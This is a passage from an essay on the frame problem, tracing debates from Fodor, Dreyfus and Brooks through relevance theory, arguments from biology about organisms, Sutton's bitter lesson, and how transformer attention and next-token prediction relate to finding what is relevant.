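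The other part of the mind forms beliefs, and can use anything the person knows. Fodor's argument about it comes to this:

1. People form beliefs quickly, and most of these beliefs are reasonable.
2. Forming beliefs is isotropic, which means that anything one believes might turn out to bear on any question.
3. It also depends on the whole body of one's beliefs, because how far to accept a new belief depends on how well it fits with all the others.
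4. Each step of a computation depends only on local features of the symbols it works on, such as their shape and order.
5. Such a process could take account of everything a person believes by going through all of it, which would take far too long. Otherwise it would have to go straight to the beliefs that matter, and nobody can say how it would recognise them.
6. So computation, understood in this way, doesn't explain how people form beliefs.

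Fodor took premises 2 and 3 from science, where, as he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy". Dietrich and Fields give the example of Mendel's work on heredity, which early twentieth-century biologists regarded as a rival to Darwin's theory but biologists now regard as part of the same subject. Everyday beliefs can be connected in equally unexpected ways. For example, the price of lemons is irrelevant to whether your neighbour is at home, unless he grows lemons and drives to the market whenever the price is high.

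Fodor called the property in premise 3 "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that evidence bears on our beliefs as a group rather than one at a time. Suppose two theories explain the same observations, and a scientist prefers the one that makes her overall picture of the world simpler. She can't identify that theory by its wording, because the same sentence can simplify one set of beliefs and complicate another.

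Premise 4 comes from the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like symbols according to their form. A program can get from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" by matching shapes, without consulting anything else it has stored. It is harder to see how matching shapes could determine whether adding B makes the whole set of stored sentences simpler.

*Yes, it does*, a reply to *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, separates two worries in the book, one about global properties like simplicity and the other about relevance. The first seems weaker to me, because local steps can add up to a fact about the whole. For example, a program can count the axioms in a theory although no single axiom contains the count. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, go further and argue that this part of Fodor's case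 defeats itself. But counting the axioms means visiting every one, which brings back the problem of time in premise 5.

Fodor's example for premise 5 is someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. He wrote that everything the person believes is "vastly too large a space to have to search". Even if the person searches only part of it, something has to determine when to end the search. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

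Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, quote Fodor as saying that cognitive processes in general probably aren't computations, and that "it's a mystery, not just a problem" what kind of theory to try next. In 1987 he argued that science can do without a theory of relevance because human scientists find what is relevant without one. AI researchers have to build the scientist, so he thought AI couldn't succeed until somebody had solved the frame problem.

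If the argument's premises are true, a theory of how people form beliefs is missing, and finding one would be an explanatory breakthrough. But to show that nobody can build a machine that finds what is relevant, Fodor would also need to show that people can only build what they can explain. Evolution produced brains without a theory of relevance, and McCarthy and Hayes allowed that programmers might get intelligence in the same way. The argument is also about computation over sentence-like symbols, so it may not apply to neural networks.

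### Fridgeons

Fodor had a separate objection to the law of inertia, which is usually justified by saying that most actions leave most things unchanged. He argued that whether this is true depends on how we count changes, and he invented a property to show it. A particle is a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a very small action changes a huge number of things.

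Murray Shanahan replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this isn't a difficulty in logic, since it is easy to describe the effect concisely. One formula is enough:

Fridgeon(x, s) ≡ Particle(x) ∧ On(fridge, s)

Something is a fridgeon in a given situation if and only if it is a particle and the fridge is on. A program can apply inertia to the fridge alone and use this definition to work out which things are fridgeons, so it needs no axioms about individual particles. Shanahan thinks Fodor's real question is the metaphysical one of what makes "red" and "in the garden" the right properties to apply inertia to, and "fridgeon" the wrong one.

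As Shanahan notes, Nelson Goodman had already raised much the same question about induction. Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things before a certain date, say next New Year's Day, and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the pattern to continue, we will predict green emeralds next year when we describe the evidence with "green", but blue ones when we describe the same evidence with "grue".

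Patrick Hayes retorted that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", and that there are plenty of practical reasons to prefer green to grue. Seager answers in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* that Hayes has these reasons because he has already chosen his categories and only needs to pass them on to the machine. A machine that had to manage in any surroundings would need a way to find good categories by itself.

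Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, suggest how a mind might avoid fridgeons. If you learn that some food has been in the fridge, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and more follows from that. If you learn that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing further follows, so a mind that tries to save effort won't bother with the concept. This explanation works less well for grue. If an emerald is grue, it will be blue next year, which would matter a lot to a jeweller. Sperber and Wilson add that cognition works mostly through roughly true theories, which give an organism some control over its surroundings. But before New Year's Day, nobody can test "grue" against "green" by looking at emeralds.

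Fodor didn't expect a quick answer. Dietrich and Fields quote his remark about a vocabulary in which the shortest description of the world would always be the best theory available. He thought scientists could write this vocabulary only if they understood what kinds of things exist so well that most of science would be finished.

### Do people really manage it?

There are several objections to premise 1, that people form reasonable beliefs quickly. McDermott, defending the sleeping dog strategy, argues that people fail to foresee things too. Dennett agrees that people plan rather badly. He suggests we seldom paint ourselves into corners because we remember stories about fools who did, and because we keep checking our progress.

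Seager gives the grimmer example of a man whose job was to clean out petrol tankers. He was filling one with water to force out the flammable vapour. When he came back to check the water level, it was too dark to see inside, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He missed the very short inference that the flame could ignite the vapour he was trying to remove. R1 made the same kind of mistake with its wagon.

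Sperber and Wilson argue that nobody meets Fodor's standard for rational thinking. In 1987 Fodor called modules irrational because they attend to less than all the evidence that is relevant and available, which suggests that rational thinking attends to all of it. In Sperber and Wilson's example, you are choosing a main course for Granny. You remember that she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. So you buy veal shanks, forgetting that she once said you can't find good veal any more. This is a sensible way to choose a dinner, but it leaves out evidence you had. They also ask why the standard should cover only your own memory, when libraries and other people's memories contain relevant evidence too.

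Dietrich and Fields go further, arguing that any method of leaving things out might leave out something relevant, because we usually discover what was relevant only afterwards, as with Mendel. To rule this out, a mind would have to check every fact in the universe before adopting a single belief. They conclude that no computer or other physical system could do this, so people can't be doing it either. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* likewise traces Fodor's argument to a norm of rationality that is impossible to satisfy.

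The comparison with science also makes ordinary thinking look more impressive than it is. *So how does the mind work* objects that Fodor conflates one person's common sense with what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia. His argument depends on thinking that is both quick and open to evidence from anywhere. Scientists connect distant subjects, but it can take them decades, while the person cooking for Granny is quick and misses things.

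These replies refute premise 1 if it means that people use all the relevant evidence. But Fodor also made the more modest claim that people use "a nonarbitrary sample" of the evidence. As the cook, you meet that standard. Out of everything you know about Granny, you thought of the restaurant and the kedgeree rather than her shoe size or the colour of her front door, and someone still has to explain why. This is why Shanahan and Baars call human fallibility "a red herring", even though they reject Fodor's pessimism. Even a person who often misses things finds what matters far more often than R1D1 would.

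### Quick and cheap methods

Other critics accept that people usually find what matters but reject premise 5. They argue that a mind can use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, so it doesn't need to go through everything it knows or know beforehand exactly which parts matter.

Sperber and Wilson have the most detailed account of how this might work. They measure relevance by two things: how much a piece of information changes what you believe, and how much effort it takes to process. Suppose you have bought a lottery ticket, and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. You might learn one of these things:

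- You have won $500.
- You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- Exactly one of these two claims is true: that you didn't win $500, and that 49 isn't the square root of 2207.

The first statement is more relevant than the second because it tells you more. It is also more relevant than the third because it takes less effort to understand, since you have to do some arithmetic to see that the third implies the same thing.

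A mind can't calculate the relevance of every fact in advance, since the calculation would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson propose that people start with whatever they notice and recall most easily. This can work only because what they notice and recall isn't random. Evolution and learning have shaped people to notice moving objects more than still ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes.

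Sperber and Wilson also have an answer to Hamlet's problem. A person usually has several lines of thought competing for attention, and puts more effort into those that keep producing results and less into those that have stopped. A mind that works this way will sometimes give up just before a great discovery, but Sperber and Wilson accept this because hardly anyone makes great discoveries.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers also tries to show that flexible thinking needn't take too much computation. He suggests that sentences of natural language combine the results of different modules, and that the mind has a "supposer" that creates new sentences to consider. In later work he drew on the "fast and frugal" heuristics studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. For example, someone asked which of two cities is larger can pick the one she has heard of, without going through what she knows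 about either. This works surprisingly well, but most decisions aren't choices of this kind.

Fodor thought appealing to heuristics missed the point, and the philosopher Sheldon Chow defended a version of this objection in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a heuristic limits the search, but someone still has to say where the limit should go. Chow separated the problem of keeping the search short from the problem of making sure it finds the right things. Heuristics can solve the first without solving the second. A robot that considered only the last three facts it had stored would never run out of time, but it would hardly ever think of the bomb.

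This seems right to me as a complaint about explanation. Sperber and Wilson's method works because memory tends to bring up useful things together, and they say they have no theory of memory of their own. They replace the question of how a mind searches everything it knows with the question of how its memory came to be so well organised. The second question is much easier to study, but they don't answer it.

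Because a useful fact sometimes doesn't look useful, Dietrich and Fields propose a "promiscuous" search, which compares a new idea almost indiscriminately with beliefs that resemble it only slightly. Most of these comparisons lead nowhere, so it would help to make many at once.

### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor and Dennett have in mind a machine with one central process that goes through facts one at a time. They call the design of Dennett's third robot "absurd" because it works this way.

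They begin by asking why a large stock of beliefs should be a problem. If a computer stores items in a sorted tree, each comparison rules out about half of those that remain, so finding one item among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. Doubling the number of items adds one more. Search engines find every page that mentions two given words in a fraction of a second. The size of the stock therefore doesn't show that premise 5 is true.

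Brains presumably don't contain sorted trees, so Shanahan and Baars turn to global workspace theory, which Baars had developed as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. When one wins, its information goes to all the others, and they compete again. Conscious thought is the series of winners, so it happens one step at a time even though the processes run in parallel.

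Their example is someone who looks at an inkblot and sees an elephant. In Fodor's picture, as they understand it, the mind would check whether the blot is a face, then whether it is a butterfly, and so on until it came to elephants. In their own picture, one process is always ready to respond to elephant-like shapes and becomes active when such a shape appears, so the mind doesn't have to go through a list.

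Analogies are a harder test, because they connect subjects that had seemed unrelated. Shanahan and Baars look at several computer models of how people find analogies. One model, ARCS, builds a network of possible matches between the current situation and those in memory. On an ordinary serial computer, the time this takes can grow with the square of the number of stored situations, so a memory ten times as large could take a hundred times as long. Another model, MAC/FAC, crudely compares the current situation with everything in memory, then compares the best few matches carefully. If each stored situation has its own matching process, the crude comparisons all happen at once, and a larger memory takes no longer to search.

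This is a good reply to the claim that the search would take too long, but the winning process also has to be the relevant one. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance, with the highest rating winning. For the inkblot, the rating can come from how closely the shape resembles an elephant. In Dennett's story, when the robot considers PULLOUT, the process that holds the fact about the bomb would have to give itself a high rating, and the process that holds the colour of the walls would have to give itself a low one. Shanahan and Baars don't explain what would determine these ratings. They cite brain scans in which words that people consciously saw activated much more of the brain than words they didn't, but the scans are evidence for the workspace rather than for any way of judging relevance.

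In the encyclopedia, Shanahan makes a similar point about search engines. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

Ronald de Sousa suggested in 1987 that emotions do part of this job, and Seager develops the idea. Emotions direct attention quickly and without effort to what matters. Someone who is frightened of a bomb doesn't spend much time on the colour of the walls. But the man with the cigarette lighter apparently wasn't frightened, and fear can only help if it picks out the right things to be afraid of.

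### Dietrich's case that AI has not solved it

Twenty-five years after his paper with Fields, Eric Dietrich (2020) argues in *When Science Confronts Philosophy* that AI has solved neither the logical nor the philosophical problem. He gives the example of putting a pot of water on the stove. You should now expect the lid's handle to be hot, but you needn't reconsider how many tyres your car has. It is less clear whether you should reconsider the temperature of Antarctica, since stoves all over the world help to warm it. You would need to go through everything you believe to be sure of finding every belief that the pot affects, and that would take too long.

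According to Dietrich, people update the beliefs that seem obviously relevant and ignore the rest. This usually works, but it is also how people lose their keys. They put the keys somewhere unusual and don't update their belief about where the keys are. He thinks AI does much the same. The logical solutions all limit their scope in some way, so he calls them "heuristic avoidances" of the problem and says "more or less solved" means not solved. He also thinks a perfectly general law of inertia is impossible, because actions can change which things are relevant to each other. Often we can only act and then see what else has changed.

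This asks too much of the logicians. Reiter set out to state concisely what actions leave unchanged, given a list of their effects, and his axioms do that for the cases they cover. Nobody expected the logicians to find effects missing from the list, such as a stove warming Antarctica. Dietrich's argument is stronger against the claim that AI has a general method for finding what is relevant, since the methods he discusses all depend on restrictions that somebody chose. But his further claim that the problem is permanent rests partly on his belief that philosophy never solves its major problems, so readers who don't share that belief have less reason to accept the claim.

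His account also weakens Fodor's 1987 argument that AI couldn't succeed without solving the frame problem. If Dietrich is right, people haven't solved it either, and they get by with rules of thumb that sometimes fail. A machine with equally good rules of thumb could then be as intelligent as a person, even if nobody could explain why those rules worked.

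## The view that intelligence rests on skill and a body, not stored descriptions

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, thought that skilled people find what matters without following rules, so he didn't think AI needed better rules of thumb. In his view, AI ran into the relevance problem because researchers tried to build intelligence out of stored descriptions and rules for using them.

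### The regress of contexts

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Minsky, who ran MIT's AI lab, expected a few million facts about objects and their functions to give a machine common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which of those facts mattered in a given situation.

Minsky's solution was to give each stereotyped situation a frame listing the facts that normally matter there. Suppose a robot sees a wrapped box on a table. At a birthday party, the box is a present that the robot should leave for the child to open. At a post office, it's a parcel, and the robot should look at the address. The robot has to work out which frame applies before it can use one. It could look for candles, but people also light candles in churches and during power cuts. To know which features of the room to go by, it would need a frame for recognising parties, and then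 some way of knowing when to use that frame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hubert Dreyfus's 1992 conclusion that if a program can recognise a context only by features that a broader context makes relevant, "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts".

According to Dreyfus, programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the regress by writing programs for "micro-worlds", artificial situations where they decided beforehand which few features could matter. They expected to extend these programs to everyday life, but nobody managed it.

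Dreyfus accepted that the regress stops for people, since they do recognise birthday parties, but he thought it stops in skill rather than in a final rule. He took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Heidegger's example was a hammer. Telling a machine that hammers are for hammering only gives it one more fact, and leaves out the nails, the thing someone is building and the skill of using the tool. Likewise, someone leaving a room normally just goes out, without identifying the door and inferring that it opens. In Dreyfus's terms, the situation "solicits" the action.

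Merleau-Ponty's work suggested how people come to see situations this way. A newcomer to a city has to think about every turning, but after some months she sees which streets lead home. Her experience has changed how the city looks to her, so she doesn't need to search through facts about it. If she takes a wrong turning, she learns to tell similar streets apart.

Fodor wanted a theory of how the mind searches its beliefs, while Dreyfus denied that everyday skill involves such a search. He thought that the frame problem arose from a mistaken view of the mind, and that the breakthrough AI needed was a different view.

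This account convincingly describes what it's like to be good at something, but it is weaker evidence about how the brain does it. People aren't aware of searching for relevant facts when they open a door, but they also aren't aware of how their brains work out the distance to the handle, so a great deal of computation could go on unnoticed.

### Robots that use the world as their model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar conclusion from engineering. In 1986 he criticised robots that planned their movements from an internal description of their surroundings. He built his own out of layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. In an early robot, the bottom layer moved away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places it could detect. The layers ran at the same time, with no central program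 keeping a description of the room, and the higher layers could influence what the lower ones did.

Brooks's slogan was that "the best model of the world is the world itself". He later said his robot could handle the frame problem because it had no internal description to go out of date. If someone moves a chair, the sensors detect it in its new position, and the robot has no stored description to correct.

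This removes the logical frame problem for such a robot, but its sensors detect only what is there now. In Dennett's story, a robot that relied on its sensors alone would discover that the bomb had come out with the wagon only after both were outside.

Dreyfus thought Brooks had made an important advance, but complained that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Their designer had already decided what their sensors could pick up, and Brooks had put off the question of learning, so the robots couldn't adapt if what mattered changed. Dreyfus therefore said that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

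Dreyfus made the same complaint about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented blocks by their roles, such as being the block close enough to kick, rather than tracking each one as a separate object. Different blocks could fill the same role at different times. Dreyfus admired this and wrote that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus had. But a rule still determined how Pengi responded to a nearby block, and Pengi learned nothing from playing.

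After building insect-like robots, Brooks set out with Dennett to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to talk, coordinate its hands and eyes, and protect itself from harm. By 2007 it was in a museum. Dreyfus wrote that it had achieved none of its goals. Dennett told him that there had been progress on all of them, and blamed the slower than expected pace on a lack of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the mistake was to assume that one could reach human intelligence by adding to what worked for insects. His brother joked that this kind of reasoning would make the first monkey to climb a tree a pioneer of space travel. Brooks was willing to consider that robots were missing something basic about living things, and that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it".

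### Attractors and changes of context

Dreyfus had higher hopes for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley. Freeman recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that first processes smells. When the rabbit sniffed a smell it had learned, activity across the whole area settled into a characteristic pattern. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for familiar smells changed too, which would be odd if the brain stored a fixed record of each one.

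Freeman explained this with attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever you let it go. Past experience shapes the attractors, so a hungry rabbit that smells a carrot can go straight into a state of readiness to eat. On this account, the rabbit doesn't first identify the carrot and then look up whether carrots matter. According to the encyclopedia, Dreyfus was impressed that the attractors sort possible responses by their significance without representing anything.

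Freeman's account works best for situations that resemble earlier ones. Michael Wheeler, a philosopher sympathetic to Heidegger, distinguished finding what is relevant within a context from finding it across contexts. He called the second problem the "inter-context" frame problem.

Within a single context, a special-purpose mechanism may be enough, as Barbara Webb's robot models of crickets illustrate. A female cricket has an ear on each front leg, and an air-filled tube joins the two. Sound reaches each eardrum both from outside and through the tube. For sounds close to the pitch of a male's song, this makes the response stronger on the side nearer the singer, and she turns that way. Other sounds don't guide her properly, so she never has to consider whether they are relevant to finding a mate, though this mechanism doesn't help her judge relevance in other tasks.

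To handle changes of context, Wheeler proposed a system in which the effect of each part depends on the effects of many others and influences them in turn. Such a system could reorganise itself as circumstances changed, because no part would have a fixed job. But the weather works in much the same way without finding anything relevant, so Wheeler still needs to explain why the system would reorganise itself appropriately.

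Dreyfus was no more specific. He wrote that when something unexpected matters, our familiarity with the world lets us "step back and figure out what is relevant and how". As the encyclopedia points out, he didn't explain how we figure this out, which is what Fodor wanted to know.

### Miracchi's updated frame problem

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, also treats the body as central but gives computation a larger role. Her example is the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you don't show up empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in any wording, and you may bring wine, flowers or a toy for your colleague's child. But the same words might be a request for advice on how to invite someone else, and you might have bought the same wine for yourself. Miracchi concludes that no program could capture the rule by linking particular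 sights and sounds to particular movements.

She thinks the trouble is that computation responds only to the form of its inputs, while people respond to what things mean, which depends on how those things relate to the world. She compares intelligence to an animal's ability to keep its body temperature steady. Many mechanisms contribute to that ability, and one can often take over if another fails, so none of them is the ability itself. Similarly, she suggests, computation might help produce intelligence without being identical to it. Her updated frame problem is how to organise a machine's computation, body and surroundings so that the machine as a whole responds to what is relevant.

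Miracchi expects people will eventually solve this, starting with simple robots. She and her colleagues describe six examples from research on legged robots that use what their surroundings let them do. The simpler robots do this without explicitly representing these opportunities. The results are modest, and she says behaviour as complex as her everyday human examples is still out of reach.

As part of her case against purely formal systems, she also predicts that they will copy intelligent behaviour only in specialised and tightly controlled conditions. This prediction has held up poorly, since language models without bodies can now handle a dinner invitation in almost any wording. They may not respond to meaning in her sense, but they are far less brittle than she expected.

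### Whether finding what is relevant is a computation

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and argue that picking out what is relevant can't be a computation at all. By an algorithm they mean a finite set of instructions that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry out. Algorithms operate in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem. Living things are in a "large world", where they first have to work out what the problem is. The argument comes to this:

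1. Before an algorithm can solve a problem, something has to settle the goal, the possible actions and the features that count.
2. Nobody can list in advance all the features of the large world that might matter, and they have no property in common by which to recognise them.
3. If another algorithm were to choose the features, it would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on without end.
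4. Living things do find what is relevant.
5. So they don't do it by running an algorithm.

This is close to Dreyfus's regress, but it applies to every kind of computation. It also applies to the quick, simple rules of thumb that Fodor's critics recommend, because a creature has to notice the right features of a situation before it can tell which rule suits it.

Jaeger and colleagues think living things manage this because they have to keep themselves alive. A cell builds and repairs its own parts, and if it stops, it dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, which isn't true of a program. A bacterium may come across food and poison in the same place, which gives it reason both to approach and to stay away. What it does next changes its opportunities, and these affect which of its goals matters most. Jaeger and colleagues argue that nobody could specify all the goals, actions and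 opportunities beforehand, because they keep changing one another.

A companion paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), concludes that an algorithm has no frame problem to solve because its small world contains only one frame. *Genealogies of organizational closure* argues that language models lack the kind of autonomy that organisms have because people set their objectives and training from outside.

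Part of the case rests on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that organisms are "closed to efficient causation". Roughly, this means that whatever makes an organism's parts is itself made within the organism. For example, enzymes help to build a cell, and the cell makes its own enzymes, while a factory normally buys its machines from other factories. Rosen concluded that no machine could be organised this way.

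Researchers still disagree about whether Rosen proved his claim. *Integral Biomathics* describes critics who concluded that his central proof is wrong. *Closing the Loop* (2024) defends a narrower reading of Rosen, that sequential models of computation can't capture this kind of self-reference. It represents such a system as a set of machines that communicate with one another. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) holds that a system is either fully closed or not closed at all, so adding more mechanical parts will never turn a machine into an organism. It also accepts that each part of an organism, on its own, is a mechanism.

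In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on the same tradition in biology but reach a less absolute conclusion. They warn that treating agency as a basic property of life comes close to vitalism, the idea that living things have a special ingredient, unless one can explain how agency emerged from simpler matter. They split agency into several conditions that researchers could test for separately, in artificial systems as well as in cells.

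Others reject the contrast between life and computation. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* argues that organisms compute when they combine outside signals with their internal state and past experience. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that simple organisms seem to follow rules too. If the meaning of a program's behaviour exists only in an observer's mind, the same could be true of a bacterium's. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on the frame of reference one chooses, but offers no formal proof.

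Jaeger and colleagues deny that an algorithm can completely capture the process of finding what is relevant, but they allow that it can mimic the process, and their argument sets no limit on how well. So even if Rosen was right, their argument does not rule out an algorithm with general intelligence, if that means performing as well as people do.

### Systems that learn

Both regress arguments have the same gap. They show that a system can't choose every frame by first consulting another frame, but the system need not have chosen its first frame. Jaeger and colleagues say that bacteria came to distinguish good from bad through trial and error over countless generations. Bacteria evolved a response to sugar through selection, so they don't have to decide first whether sugar is worth considering.

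Training can do something similar for a neural network. It adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network responds to some features of its input and ignores others. The computer follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but it has no rule that candles matter at birthday parties. Dreyfus's regress was about rules for what matters, so it doesn't apply to the network.

Jaeger and colleagues answer that the framing is still there implicitly, because people choose what the network should optimise. That is true, and it matters for whether a machine has goals of its own, but much less for whether it can find what is relevant to a goal. For instance, Dennett's robot didn't need to care about its battery to notice that a bomb on the wagon would spoil the plan.

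Dreyfus had taken networks seriously much earlier. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, contrasts programs that manipulate symbols with attempts to model the brain, and opens with two psychologists' remark that information is better thought of as "evoked" than "found". But Dreyfus doubted that a network would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a machine would pick the ones people find natural only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Some philosophers also argue that the relevance problem arises for networks. These doubts are reasonable, but researchers have to test them by seeing what trained networks do in unfamiliar situations, because the regress argument can't settle them.

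### What the programme has built

None of the robots described here has shown open-ended competence. Brooks's ideas did lead to a useful product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and the company he co-founded sold millions of them. Early Roombas cleaned floors quite well without a map, changing direction when they bumped into furniture. But they had only one job, and their designers had decided what mattered for it. Later models build a map of the house, which lets them clean in orderly rows and return to where they left off.

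Robotics research has also gone back to internal models. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) surveys robots that learn from their own experience, somewhat as infants do. It borrows the idea of affordances, the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular body, from the psychological tradition that also influenced Dreyfus's followers. A robot must learn its affordances for itself, since what it can do with a door depends on its arms. But the survey treats what the robot learns as an internal model of the world, which the robot can use to predict what will happen if it pushes the door.

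## The view that learning from data removes the problem

In symbolic AI, people chose the fluents, listed the effects of each action and decided what was relevant. Nobody does this for a neural network. Those who hold this view think that both frame problems came from putting knowledge into machines by hand, and that a machine trained on enough examples would learn what persists and what matters along with everything else.

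The idea is older than large language models. *Reinforcement Learning and the Frame Problem* (2005) traced the problem to the nature of symbolic processing. It added that many researchers had never considered networks as an alternative, because critics had long thought networks could represent less than symbols.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument for learning over hand-built knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton describes a pattern that he saw repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, and this helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes their program.

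In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

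Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods for discovering them. He would leave out space and objects, and presumably frame axioms too. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that this conflicts directly with Fodor, who thought some abilities had to come from the kind of representation built into a mind.

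Chess and Go are weak evidence about whether learning can work out what is relevant, because everything that matters is on the board. Speech recognition is a better example, because it has to cope with accents and background noise that nobody listed beforehand. Sutton's lesson also doesn't endorse language models, which learn mostly from what people have written. According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he and David Silver later called for systems that learn from their own experience instead.

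### What prediction teaches

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how training works. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss for one token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

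Suppose a story begins with Anna hanging her red coat in the hall. She cooks dinner, then puts on her ... coat. The next word is "red". A model that didn't use the first sentence might give ten colours equal probability, so "red" would get 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. A model that did use it might give "red" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Over billions of examples, training favours weights that carry the colour forward unchanged by the dinner, so nobody has to write a rule that cooking doesn't change the colour of coats.

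Writers seldom mention that things have stayed the same, but the rest of the text usually depends on it. A story based on the telephone example from 1969 would have the man look up the number and then dial, without mentioning that the telephone was still there.

The network can learn exceptions in the same way. If the coat falls into a vat of blue dye while Anna is cooking, "red" becomes less likely and "blue" more likely. Logicians had to invent non-monotonic logics to handle such exceptions, but conditional probabilities already can, because the probability of "red" given the whole story can be much lower than its probability given the first half. Probabilities also come in degrees, so a model can rate $20 left in someone's wallet as more likely to still be there later than $20 left on a shop counter.

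The drawback of learning is that it doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. A network assigns probabilities to continuations and can give a high probability to a false one, whereas anything a program proves from Reiter's axioms is true if the axioms are true.

Millière and Buckner describe an experiment suggesting that networks can learn what persists. Researchers trained a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move places one disc, flips some others and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. The network was never given the rules or a picture of the board, yet researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to change one disc, the network's next moves were legal on the altered board.

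Later work found that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflicted, rather than one consistent procedure. It had learned persistence well enough to play legally, but its rules were less tidy than those a logician would write.

### Attention as a relevance score

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most language models now use some version of it. Earlier networks processed text one word at a time and had to compress all the preceding words into a single list of numbers. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on any earlier word.

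The network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies this vector by three tables of learned weights to get three more:

- The query describes, roughly, what kind of information would be useful at this point in the text.
- The key describes what kind of information the word has to offer.
- The value is the information that gets passed on.

To find how relevant word B is to word A, the network multiplies each number in A's query by the matching number in B's key and adds up the results. It then divides the total by the square root of the key's length, which keeps long vectors from producing huge scores. In the original transformer each key had 64 numbers, so the network divided by 8. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂ and so on into weights that add up to 1:

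weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Millière and Buckner use the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where "it" means the class. Suppose that the query for "it" gets a score of 2 with the key for "class", 0 with "student" and −1 with "because", and ignore the other words. These scores are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in a real model:

| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
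|---|---|---|---|
| class | 2 | 7.39 | 0.84 |
| student | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| because | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The middle column adds up to 8.76, and dividing each entry by this total gives the weights. The network then adds 0.84 of the value for "class", 0.11 of the value for "student" and 0.04 of the value for "because". It uses the result to update the vector for "it", which now carries mostly information about the class.

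The attention score between two words depends on the context, because each layer works on vectors that earlier layers have already adjusted to it. The bare patch of shelf can score highly in a text about cleaning the cupboard and poorly in one about making tea. This lets attention scores reflect what is relevant to the job, provided the text makes clear what the job is.

A transformer does all this several times in each attention layer. The original had eight attention heads per layer, each with its own learned queries and keys, so different heads could follow different relationships. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Modern language models usually get this right. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model did worse at agreement, which is good evidence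 that it had been using that information.

Shanahan and Baars proposed parallel processes that rate their own relevance, but they couldn't explain what would determine the ratings. In a transformer, the rating comes from multiplying a query by a key, and training has shaped both to improve the model's predictions. Dennett's R2D1 had to derive each implication before it could label it irrelevant, whereas a transformer needs only a short multiplication for each rating.

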